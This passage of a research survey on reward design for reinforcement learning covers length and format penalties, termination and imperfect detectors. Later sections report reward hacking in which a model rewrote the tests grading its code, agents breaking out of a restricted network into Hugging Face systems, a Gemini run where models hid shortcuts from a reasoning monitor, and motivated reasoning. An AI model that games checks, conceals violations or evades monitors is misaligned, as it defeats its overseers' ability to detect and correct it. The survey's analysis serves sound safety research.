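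The size of the improvement is uncertain. Two evaluations of the best search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is larger than the drop that Verma attributes to hacking. The gate also applies to the penalties, so an answer with an F1 of 0 is not penalized even for fifty useless searches. The formula for web agents avoids this by keeping the loop penalty outside the gate.

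Differences in how often the model already succeeds could reconcile the two recommendations. At Tu and colleagues' starting success rate of 18%, about a third of pairs contain at least one correct proof, and the hints raise that share. At a success rate of 1%, only 2% of pairs contain one. Larger groups help, but not enough for very hard tasks. In one run, Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics with eight answers per problem and an all-or-nothing score, and the reward was zero on about 70% of steps.

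The evidence doesn't test this explanation, because Tu and colleagues compared gates from a single starting point and Verma argues the case for web agents without an experiment. The two cases also differ in how reliable the partial credit is. A program can check the value in a form field, but a judge's opinion of a wrong proof is much easier to game. A proper test would take one model at several stages of training, when it succeeds on say 1%, 10% and 40% of attempts, and continue training from each stage with and without the gate.

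Li and Shi provide some evidence that reliable partial credit helps. They trained models to prove algebra theorems in Lean, a proof checker that can confirm when a step reduces what is left to prove. A 4-billion-parameter model that received credit for such steps reached 90% success after 4.4 rounds of training on average, against 7.0 with a reward for complete proofs alone. Both versions ended up solving nearly everything. (In an earlier single run, a larger speed-up had turned into a slowdown when they repeated it, so they used five runs per version.)

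Partial credit helped less on software bugs that were far too hard for the model. Credit for running tests and editing code raised productive actions per attempt from about 1.5 to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but the model still fixed essentially no bugs. Because those actions were rewarded directly, the increase shows that the model was learning, but not that it was getting closer to a fix.

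### Format rules

Designers often ask the model to put its answer in a marked box so that a checker can find it. When every answer is wrong, a small bonus for using the box can determine what the model learns. If only one of four wrong answers uses the box, it gets the same advantage as a single correct answer would, however small the bonus. Once all the wrong answers use the box, they earn the same reward and learning stops.

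Verma describes this as a common failure: the format score rises to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. The proposed remedy is to multiply correctness by format, so that a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing. But all wrong answers still score the same, so training still needs easier problems or some other source of partial credit.

A strict format rule can also penalise correct answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions reliably, and gave −1 to any answer in the wrong format. Llama 3.1-8B's answers quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start but did worse later in training, so a strict rule can be harmful even when a model complies with it early on.

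The gentler option is to subtract a small penalty from the reward. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a format penalty between 0 and 1, so a correct answer in the wrong format keeps a positive score. The score doesn't need to stay positive, though, as long as correct answers still rank above wrong ones. If correct and wrong answers score +1 and −1, any penalty below 2 still ranks a badly formatted correct answer above a well-formatted wrong one.

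Strict rules have had opposite results when used to stop models from writing gibberish after the answer. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and gave credit only if an end marker followed the answer, and the gibberish stopped. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested a rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, and training collapsed early. It reports that simple additive format rewards often work best. The models and the rules both differed, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

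Format rewards can also cause an inaction trap. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model that can request extra frames from a video before it answers a question. Suppose good format and a correct answer are worth 1 point each. A guess without any requests is always well formatted and is right 30% of the time, so it earns an average of 1.3 points. When the model requests frames, 40% of attempts contain a malformed request and earn nothing, and the rest are right 60% of the time, so the average is 0.96. Without the format reward, guessing averages 0.3 and requesting frames averages 0.36, so requesting frames becomes the better choice. *FrameThinker* dropped the format reward for this reason. An invalid request still ends the attempt, which forfeits the reward for a correct answer.

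### Penalties for forbidden steps

An agent can break some rules and still complete its task, for example by deleting files it did not need to touch or phoning a customer outside business hours. A reward for the outcome alone cannot teach such rules. Li and Shi's method, RLVP, adds a second score for the agent's actions. A program checks each action, subtracts λ for a forbidden one, and adds β for a required one, such as reading a file before overwriting it. Each penalty or bonus applies only to the tokens of the action that triggered it, while the outcome reward applies to the whole attempt.

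The algorithm normalises the path and outcome scores separately before combining them, so that larger differences in outcome do not mask a rare penalty. Verma warns against separate normalisation because, in the search agent, it gave minor terms, such as the one for repeated searches, as much weight as correctness. Li and Shi have only two scores, which may explain why separate normalisation worked for them.

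The full recipe also includes a few scripted demonstrations of obedient behaviour, and it phases out the path score once the agent obeys. Li and Shi tested it on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained on the outcome alone solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full recipe broke a rule in almost no episodes and still had a high success rate, for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Penalties without the demonstrations and the credit for required actions did not reliably produce agents that both obeyed and succeeded.

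In a set of file-handling tasks, Li and Shi removed or changed parts of the method one at a time:

- When they added the path score to the outcome to make a single total, the agent needed twice as many episodes to learn.
- Without the credit, more updates had no signal, and final success was lower.
- When the path score stayed in place throughout, agents drifted towards long episodes with needless steps. Phasing it out made no clear difference in theorem proving, where the credit measured real progress.
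- Three general rules, based on labels such as "observe" or "verify" for each of the agent's tools, worked almost as well as rules written by hand.

They also tested the method on TerminalBench, where agents run real commands in a computer's shell. Violations fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, and productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent was not avoiding violations by doing less. The success rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% for training on the outcome alone. The difference is within the noise, but when success is this rare, the test could easily miss a real drop in performance.

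In theorem proving, Li and Shi penalised proof steps that caused an error. With this penalty alone, success fell to zero, as one would expect, because the score gave no credit for finishing a proof. The more informative result is that adding credit for progress rescued only one run out of three. All nine runs without a penalty kept succeeding, and the most consistent used a correctness gate, in which credit counted only if the proof was eventually completed.

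The inaction trap also appeared in a test with simulated airline customers. Li and Shi penalised breaches of general rules, such as confirming before making a change, and the agent soon stopped making risky changes. Success may have been too rare at first to outweigh the penalties. Training on the outcome alone raised the average reward from 0.09 to 0.50. Using rules that matched what the task required, such as not changing a ticket that the airline does not allow to be changed, avoided the inaction, but the average reward reached only 0.35.

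Li and Shi advise designers to penalise specific bad actions instead of a lack of progress, and never to let the penalty replace the reward for the outcome. The airline test suggests that an agent must also be able to obey the rule and still have a reasonable chance of completing the task. The method depends on a program that catches violations reliably, since a penalty that applies only to visible violations can teach an agent to hide them.

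### Length penalties and the token limit

A token limit is a termination, and because the final answer usually comes last, a model that reaches the limit forfeits the whole reward. A sound argument that is one line short of its conclusion then scores the same as nonsense. *DAPO* (2025) treats this as noise in the reward and tests two remedies. One is to leave cut-off answers out of the update, much as an algorithm for robots can avoid treating a time limit as a failure. The other is a penalty that grows as the answer approaches the limit:

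$$P(\ell) = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le 16{,}384\\[2pt] -\dfrac{\ell - 16{,}384}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < \ell \le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1 & \ell > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

Here ℓ is the length in tokens, and 20,480 is the limit. *DAPO* adds P to a score of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, scores 0.5. A correct answer at the limit scores 0, which is higher than the score of any wrong answer.

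The penalty gives shorter wrong answers higher scores than longer ones, so when all the answers to a problem are wrong, the model learns only to write less. *DAPO* avoids this because its resampling step considers only correctness and discards such groups even when their scores differ. Without this step, the penalty can still train the model on groups where every answer is wrong.

*DAPO* added its techniques one at a time and measured accuracy after each on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Leaving cut-off answers out of training raised accuracy from 30% to 36%, and the graded penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. Resampling, added last, produced the largest gain, from 42% to 50%. The gains might differ if the techniques were added in another order.

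Later results for the length penalty are less favourable. *VL Norm* (2025) found that neither remedy helped a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game. Leaving out cut-off answers led to the longest answers, probably because excessive length was no longer penalised, while the graded penalty led to the shortest answers and restricted exploration. *DARTS* (2026) keeps *DAPO*'s settings and reports that a larger length penalty lowered performance by 2% to 7%.

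The penalty must also match the scale of the reward. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, subtracting a full point at the length limit gives a long correct answer the same score as a short wrong one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) therefore halves *DAPO*'s penalty for its 0-to-1 reward. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) instead sets a minimum reward so that length alone cannot reduce it to zero.

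Where the penalty begins also matters. *ReSPO* (2026) uses a limit of 8,192 tokens and a penalty range of 4,096, so the penalty covers the last half of the allowed length, whereas in *DAPO* it covers only the last fifth.

### Multiplying by a length factor

Group Relative Reward Rescaling, the method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiplies the reward R by a penalty factor that depends on length:

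$$\hat R = R \cdot S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers to the same problem, so a harder problem that needs longer answers gets a larger allowance. With α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%.

When R is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to a length penalty behind a correctness gate. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, and a correct one scores S, which is its reward of 1 minus a penalty of 1 − S. The table compares this with *DAPO*'s penalty and with a plain cut-off, assuming the group's answers average 10,000 tokens.

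| Answer | Cut-off at 16,384 tokens | *DAPO*'s penalty | Length factor, α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | −1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, 18,432 tokens | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |

The length factor favours shorter correct answers at every length, whereas *DAPO*'s penalty does not vary with length below 16,384 tokens. Like any penalty factor, it works only if rewards are never negative. If wrong answers scored −1, the long one would end up with −0.62 and the short one with −0.86, so the longer wrong answer would score higher.

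With continuous rewards, such as ratings of chat answers, a plain gate needs a threshold, and an answer that rises just above it can lose most of its reward. Suppose the gate applies the length penalty only to answers rated above 0.5. An answer twice the average length scores 0.49 if it is rated 0.49, but 0.11 if it is rated 0.51, because it then loses 0.40 for length. Multiplying the rating by a factor that depends on length avoids this jump. Length then matters most for good answers. Cutting this answer from twice to half the average length adds 0.23 to its score if it is rated 0.9, but 0.05 if it is rated 0.2.

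*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tested several thresholds in chat training. All gave lower rewards than training without a length penalty, and answers became shorter than before training. The paper attributes this to the jumps. But the α it lists for chat is only 0.00133, which would make the jump in the example about 0.003 points. If the threshold tests used that value, something else probably contributed, such as the additive penalty above the threshold, which lets a model trade quality for brevity.

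The paper also argues that length has little influence when rewards are low. This holds when the answers in a group differ in quality. If every answer is rated 0.2, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation turns those small differences into full-sized advantages. The same happens when every answer is correct, so even a tiny α gives the longer answers negative advantages.

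The paper sets α to the largest value at which, in 99.9% of groups, an answer with the top reward and average length scores at least the group's average. When every answer in a group gets the top reward, this condition fails unless all the answers have the same length, so the method discards such groups.

With these settings, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on the 2024 AIME with answers averaging 7,923 tokens. The same training without a length penalty gave 57.1% and 11,079 tokens. On one programming benchmark, a model of the same size scored slightly lower with the factor than without it, 41.6% against 42.4%, but used about a third fewer tokens. In chat, an 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the factor, and its answers were half as long.

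An additive length score did badly at every weight tested in the paper, because the model shortened its answers at the expense of quality. This result doesn't show whether the length factor is better than *DAPO*'s penalty, which doesn't affect most answers and never applies to a group whose answers are all wrong.

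## Rules enforced by an imperfect detector

A penalty or a termination applies only if something notices the violation, such as a speed camera, a checking program or a second model. Most detectors miss some violations. If a detector catches a violation with probability q, breaking the rule pays when the gain g exceeds the average sanction:

$$g > qP \;\;\text{(additive penalty } P\text{)} \qquad\qquad g > qF \;\;\text{(termination with forfeited return } F\text{)}$$

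On the crowded pavement, the delivery robot gains 0.4 points from each step of speeding. To deter speeding, the penalty P has to exceed 0.4 points if a camera catches every such step, 0.8 if it catches half of them, and 40 if it catches 1%. The designer can raise P to any of these values, but F, the loss from ending the episode, cannot exceed what the robot would still have earned.

Suppose the camera catches 1% of speeding steps and each catch ends the trip. The robot's best policy is to obey for the first 49 steps, while it has more than 40 points to lose, and to speed for the last 51. This policy averages 69.5 points, compared with 60 for obeying throughout. Also deducting 40 points for a catch would remove the reason to speed.

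The threat of losing credit does not deter an agent that expects to earn none. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their restricted network and into some of Hugging Face's systems. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, trace this partly to the size of the sanction. Most of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification, which meant they would lose the credit for that task.

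Suppose an unauthorised attempt finds the answer half the time, the answer is worth 1 point, and the detector catches 90% of violations, which then earn nothing. The attempt earns 0.05 points on average, while stopping earns 0. At any detection rate below 100%, the attempt earns more on average than stopping unless something else reduces its reward. A penalty of 0.06 points would make stopping the better choice, as would a reward of 0.06 points for stopping.

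### When a larger penalty does not help

Raising the penalty P to offset a low detection probability q works for an agent that maximises its average return. GRPO only approximates this, because it divides each score's difference from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose four of eight otherwise identical trips include some speeding. If the camera catches none of them, the speeding trips get advantages of +1 and the others get −1, however little reward the speeding gained. If it catches one and the penalty is huge, that trip gets −2.65 and the other seven get about +0.38, including the three that sped unnoticed. Making the penalty ten times larger barely changes these advantages.

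If the camera catches 1% of speeding trips, it catches none of the four in 96% of such groups. On average the update therefore favours speeding, however large the penalty, until the camera catches about a quarter of speeding trips. The threshold is lower when trips also differ in other ways, because the gain from speeding then has less effect on the advantages. Algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation avoid this limit, but a rare, huge penalty makes their updates very noisy.

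### False alarms

Detectors also fire when nothing is wrong. If a false alarm occurs on 1% of steps and every alarm ends the episode, a faultless robot completes a 100-step trip with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

At 1 point a step, the robot earns about 63 points on average instead of 100. Under an additive penalty of 0.5, the same alarms reduce its total by 0.5 points on average, and even an alarm on every step would subtract only 50. Graded termination falls in between. If each alarm removes a quarter of all later reward, the robot keeps on average 78% of the reward on its last step.

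False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because the robot still gets some penalties after it stops speeding. If φ is the false-alarm rate, obeying reduces the chance of a penalty only from q to φ, so a violation pays when

$$g > (q-\varphi)\,P$$

The table gives the penalty needed to deter a step of speeding that gains 0.4 points.

| Speeding steps caught | Penalty needed, no false alarms | Penalty needed, 1% false alarms |
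|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 4 | 4.4 |
| 2% | 20 | 40 |
| 1% | 40 | no penalty works |

A 100-step trip without speeding triggers one false alarm on average, so it loses the amount in the last column. When the camera catches only 2% of speeding steps, the loss is 40 of the 60 points the trip earns. If the penalty were above 60 points, the robot would score higher by staying at the depot, provided the camera does not fire there.

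False alarms also weaken termination as a deterrent. If they occur on 1% of steps, an obedient robot can expect only 38 points from a trip instead of 60, so it has less to lose by speeding.

The difference q − φ also matters for programs that mark answers right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on these programs' errors, notes that subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant part of the error. The learning signal then scales with the rate at which the program accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this on programming tasks with artificial errors. Accuracy fell when the difference was negative and improved when it was positive, in which case errors mainly changed the speed of learning. But if breaking a rule helps with the task, a positive difference is not enough to deter it, because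 the average penalty must also outweigh the gain.

### Cheating on programming tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests that graded its code. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5, so a successful cheat earned 3.5. By the time cheating took hold, the model solved about 35% of problems honestly, which is worth an average of about 1.55 points per attempt if all the code compiles. Cheating therefore earned about 1.95 points more.

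Wong and colleagues simulated imperfect monitors by flipping the correct labels at random, and subtracted 3 points from each flagged attempt. They calculate that with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating scores an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. Cheating gains 1.95 points before penalties, but it raises the average penalty by (0.9 − 0.1) × 3 = 2.4 points. At 70% accuracy, it raises the average penalty by only 1.2 points, so cheating scores higher on average unless the penalty per flag is more than about 4.9 points. At 50%, no penalty can deter cheating because the monitor flags honest attempts just as often.

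Wong and colleagues tested two real monitors, a second language model acting as a judge and a probe that reads the trained model's internal activity. These did worse than simulated monitors of equal or lower accuracy. They attribute the difference to real monitors making errors with patterns the model can learn, while the simulated errors are random. A detection rate measured before training can therefore be much too high. In three runs against the same judge, its accuracy fell by 43%.

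Light penalties from monitors that caught few cheats did not reduce cheating. Heavier penalties suppressed more of it but increased the pressure to avoid detection. With the heaviest penalties, which were proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only incorrect answers. Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs on the easiest set of problems ended in cheating, compared with every run on the hard problems. This fits the incentive, since a model that can solve more problems honestly gains less by cheating.

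*Steering RL Training*, an earlier study of the same loophole, compared penalties with *screening*, which leaves flagged attempts out of the update. With monitors that were 90% or 70% accurate, penalties reduced cheating more than screening did, but they also reduced programming ability more. Screening is similar to a sanction that only forfeits reward, because detecting a cheat does not discourage cheating and every undetected cheat still reinforces it.

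### Baum's argument

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) uses this kind of incentive analysis to explain the Hugging Face incident, in which a model carried out a cyberattack despite safety instructions it appeared to understand.

Baum starts from a training process in which the agent earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Baum's central premise is that violating an instruction sometimes yields more expected reward, after penalties, than following it. Whether this is true depends on the form of the sanction. If detection only forfeits reward, some violations will increase expected reward whenever the agent has little reward left to lose. An additive penalty can prevent this for all violations, but only if the gains from violations have an upper limit and q always exceeds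 φ by some minimum margin.

Baum argues that when violations raise average reward despite the sanctions, training favours agents that treat safety rules as obstacles over agents that treat them as evidence of what the designers intended. An agent that cares about the intention would also obey when the monitor is unlikely to detect a violation, and so would receive less reward. This part of the argument applies to any form of sanction, because it depends only on the difference in average reward.

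Baum gives a similar analysis of *motivated reasoning*, in which a model looks for justifications for what it is going to do anyway. Training can favour it even when the reward never scores the reasoning directly. In language-model training, the advantage of an attempt usually applies to every token, so reasoning that leads to a violation that increases the reward becomes more likely along with the violation. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that motivated reasoning increased during training in every task, according to a second model that rated how genuine the reasoning was. The trained models used it to justify behaviour that contradicted the written principles they were supposed to follow.

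Baum argues that separate training in good behaviour may not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell it apart from task training can learn to follow the rules only in the separate training. A larger penalty during task training would help only by making violations unprofitable there too.

Baum also argues that more training can make an agent less safe by improving its ability to evade the monitor. A larger sanction strengthens the incentive to evade, because an agent that still breaks the rule gains P points for each violation it hides that the monitor would otherwise have caught. Lowering q from 10% to 5% gains the agent 2 points per violation when the penalty is 40, but only 0.2 when it is 4. Forfeited return limits this incentive just as it limits the deterrent.

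Gans and Holden derive this trade-off in a formal model, where stronger auditing deters misconduct but makes the agents that continue conceal more, so the proportion of violators caught can fall. They show that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot find out in advance whether an audit will happen, and the penalty can be as large as necessary. But if an agent can erase the evidence and still gain overall from misconduct, no penalty or audit rate deters every type. The designer then has to reduce the gain, for example by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder.

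A better monitor raises q, so fewer violations increase the agent's expected reward. Baum accepts that this helps but objects that the incentive remains, and that a single failure could be too many with sufficiently capable AI. The objection is strongest if q keeps falling as the agent learns. If q stayed at 50% and no violation could gain more than 10 points, a penalty above 20 points would remove the incentive that Baum's central premise describes, setting aside the difficulties with group normalisation and false alarms.

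The analysis describes which behaviour the reward favours, but a given training run may not produce it. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, and OpenAI had reported a related effect, that models can develop a goal of pleasing whatever grades them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested for this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and did not find it. This is one small replication, and Baum's argument does not require a model to have that goal, since training can reinforce a violation that increases net reward whatever the model's motive.

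### The penalty on Gemini's reasoning

Google accidentally found a case of declining detection. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

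| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the penalty applied only when the model mentioned a shortcut, the share of shortcuts exposed to it fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. The average penalty per shortcut therefore fell by 28%, although the designers never lowered the penalty itself. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, as the features associated with them did, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Anyone who tracked only the model's wording would have concluded that the penalty was working.

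In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer available for scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since models can learn to take shortcuts without any monitor, as happened in Wong and colleagues' work. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

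Researchers disagree about whether to train against detectors. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on monitors that read a model's reasoning, warns that such training partly optimises for hidden misbehaviour. It also cites a few results suggesting that training against sufficiently strong and varied detectors may be safe, and it recommends keeping some detectors out of training for use in evaluation. That precaution has limits, since Wong and colleagues found that three judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy, nearly as much as the judge used in training.

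*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no penalty. When a monitor flags an attempt, the method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. Removing these parameters can also prevent cheating that the monitor did not detect. The researchers have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

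## Choosing a form for each rule

A designer can usually choose a form for a rule by answering six questions about it. In the table's last column, "experiment" means researchers trained agents with both forms, and "judgement" means designers gave reasons without testing the alternative.

| Question | Answer | Form it favours | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent undo the violation? | No | Termination plus a penalty | Judgement |
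| | Yes | Soft penalty or graded termination | Judgement |
| Does it come in degrees? | Yes | A penalty, factor or chance of termination that grows with its size | Experiment, on one robot |
| How often does an untrained agent commit it? | Nearly always | A factor with a floor, or a low ceiling that rises | Experiment |
| Does the agent learn anything useful afterwards? | Yes | Any form that lets the attempt continue | Experiment, with mixed results |
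| How reliable is the detector? | It misses many violations | Additive penalty | Calculation |
| | It raises false alarms | Soft penalty instead of termination | Calculation |
| Is some risk acceptable? | Yes | A limit on a separately counted cost | Proof and small examples |
| | No | A penalty above the break-even point, usually with termination | Proof, if nothing is random |

Termination suits a violation that the agent can't undo, and an added penalty deters the violation near the end of the episode, when the agent has little return left to lose. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a study of simulated driving, deducts 500 points for a collision and ends the episode at once. It deducts 20 points for each step the car spends off the road or in the wrong lane, but ends the episode only after one second off the road or three seconds in the wrong lane, so the car can correct a brief lapse. Every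 method in the study uses this reward, so the results don't show whether the delays help.

A gate suits only rules that an agent either keeps or breaks, because it gives every violation the same score. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), on agents that follow norms, notes that multiplying a reward by zero twice gives the same result as doing it once, so a second violation adds no further penalty. The paper also rejects subtracting a penalty, because an unlimited reward can outweigh it, as Balogh proved. Its agent instead estimates future reward and future violations separately. The objection to subtracting is weaker for a task like the delivery robot's, where a trip can earn at most 100 points.

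If an untrained policy can't avoid breaking a rule, the rule has to be enforced mildly at first. *CaRL* gives uncomfortable driving as an example, and keeps the factor for it above zero so that the car still earns some reward. *SoloParkour* (2024), a study of agile four-legged robots, follows Chane-Sane and colleagues in raising the maximum strength of its soft constraints during training. Once most attempts succeed, a hard gate leaves enough variation in score for the policy to learn from.

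Whether a violation should end the episode depends on whether the trained agent will need to recover from such violations. Chane-Sane and colleagues argue that a robot in a forbidden region needs a signal that guides it out, and that ending the episode every time removes this signal. But in Sun and colleagues' experiments, walking robots learned to move forward only if falls ended the episode.

When some risk is acceptable, the designer still has to decide what to limit. Kim and colleagues limit the *probability* of an event that the robot should avoid at every step, and this limit can be zero. They limit the *average* of a quantity that only has to stay low overall, such as a foot's speed while it touches the ground, which affects slipping.

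The answers can conflict. The robot can't undo striking a person, which favours termination with a heavy penalty. But an untrained robot may strike someone on every trip, and a heavy penalty would then lead it into the inaction trap. *CaRL* keeps the termination but makes the penalty small enough that the car does not earn less reward by starting to drive than by staying still. A designer can also begin training on empty streets.

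Li and Shi face a different conflict with agents that make real phone calls. A call outside business hours can't be undone, but each attempt is expensive, and ending it early would waste what the agent could still learn. Their method therefore lets the attempt continue after a penalty. They recommend penalising only specific actions, keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive, and checking that the agent earns credit for the compliant action, can reach it early in training and can't easily game it. Their experiments support this advice, but only for small language models on simulated tasks and benchmarks.

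### The delivery robot's full reward

The speed limit and the rule against striking people get different forms. The robot can correct its speed, the excess comes in degrees, and a beginner speeds often, so speeding gets a penalty factor with a floor. A strike ends the trip and costs T points:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} p_t\, r_t \;-\; \begin{cases} T & \text{if the trip ends in a strike}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad p_t = \max\left(f,\; e^{-x_t}\right)$$

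The trip ends at step τ, when the robot reaches the address, strikes someone or uses up its 100 steps. The speed factor p_t depends on x_t, the number of km/h over the limit, and never falls below the floor f. The progress reward r_t lies between 0 and 1, which meets the penalty factor's requirement that the reward never be negative. It counts only ground the robot has not covered before, so driving back and forth earns nothing.

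On the crowded pavement, going x km/h over the limit raises the progress reward from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4x − 0.1x² points a step, which peaks at 1 point when x is 2. The factor reduces this reward to 0.33 points at 1 km/h over and 0.14 at 2 km/h over, unless the floor is higher. Even with a floor of 0.5, a speeding step earns less than the 0.6 points earned at the limit.

Training has three stages, and the floor falls and the strike penalty rises from one stage to the next. Before each change, the designer rescores the latest batch of trips with the next stage's numbers. Training moves on only if the average score is above zero, the score for staying at the depot.

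Suppose the route is crowded throughout and too long to finish in 100 steps. Four policies behave as follows:

- The *untrained* robot earns 0.1 points of progress a step before the factor, goes 3 km/h over the limit on half of its steps, and always strikes someone after 20 steps.
- The *stationary* robot stays at the depot.
- The *reckless* robot always goes 2 km/h over the limit and strikes someone halfway through 30% of its trips.
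- The *good* robot keeps to the limit and strikes someone halfway through one trip in 10,000.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor f | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Strike penalty T | 1 | 100 | 6,000 |
| **Average score** | | | |
| Untrained | 0.5 | −98.7 | −5,998.9 |
| Stationary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reckless | 42.2 | −4.5 | −1,788.5 |
| Good | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.4 |

In stage 2, for example, a reckless trip earns 30 points if it lasts all 100 steps. If it ends halfway in a strike, it earns 15 and loses 100. The average is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × (−85) = −4.5.

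The ranking changes as intended. In stage 1, even the untrained robot scores slightly higher than the stationary one, which gives it an incentive to set out. Strikes already lower the reckless robot's score by about 8 points a trip, mostly through forfeited return. In stage 3, the good robot still scores nearly 60, but staying at the depot scores higher than driving dangerously. If training began with the stage 3 numbers, the untrained robot would score about 6,000 points less than the stationary one and would probably learn not to move.

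A penalty of 6,000 also requires a very reliable strike detector. If the detector raised a false alarm on one trip in a hundred, the good robot would lose an average of about 60 points a trip, which is all it earns.

The four scores do not reveal every flaw, because none of these robots tries every behavior that increases its reward. The factor still does not deter the robot from speeding for one step to catch a green light. If the designer considers that unacceptable, speeding at crossings needs an additive penalty of more than 6 points.

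No experiment has tested this particular reward. Its general form follows *CaRL*, which compared its own reward with Roach, an older driving reward that adds up terms for speed, position and heading. *CaRL* scored driving by multiplying the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. With updates computed from batches of 256 steps, Roach scored higher, 34 to 21, but with batches of 1,024 it scored 2 and *CaRL*'s reward scored 38. The comparison replaced the whole reward at once, so it doesn't show which part helped. The driving score may also favour *CaRL*'s reward, which multiplies progress by penalties in much the same way.

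### Eight checks on a finished reward

Scoring a few imagined trips is one of eight "sanity checks" that Knox, Allievi and colleagues proposed in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the authors. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

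| Check | What can go wrong | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints on how to drive, which can change the best policy | Hints in 13 of 19 papers, none of them clearly safe among the 8 studied closely |
| 2. Order of preference | The reward ranks two trips differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 rewards |
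| 4. Loopholes | Trained agents repeat bad behaviour that scores well | No disasters, but a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as passengers' comfort | No count |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer tunes the reward until the agent does well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
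| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the exact reward, discount factor, step length or rules for ending an episode | 9 of 10 papers |

For the second check, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, pays 1 point per metre and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 for total collision damage. In an earlier version of their paper, Knox and colleagues work out the scores for a 1-kilometre route at 60 km/h:

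| Trip | Score |
|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 |

The collision ends the episode, so the car also loses the 500 points it could have earned on the second half of the route. This makes arriving better than crashing, but a car that is certain to crash still scores higher by setting out than by staying put.

The third check asks how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. One reward for crossing intersections gives 0.8 for a safe crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. The break-even success rate p satisfies

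$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1$$

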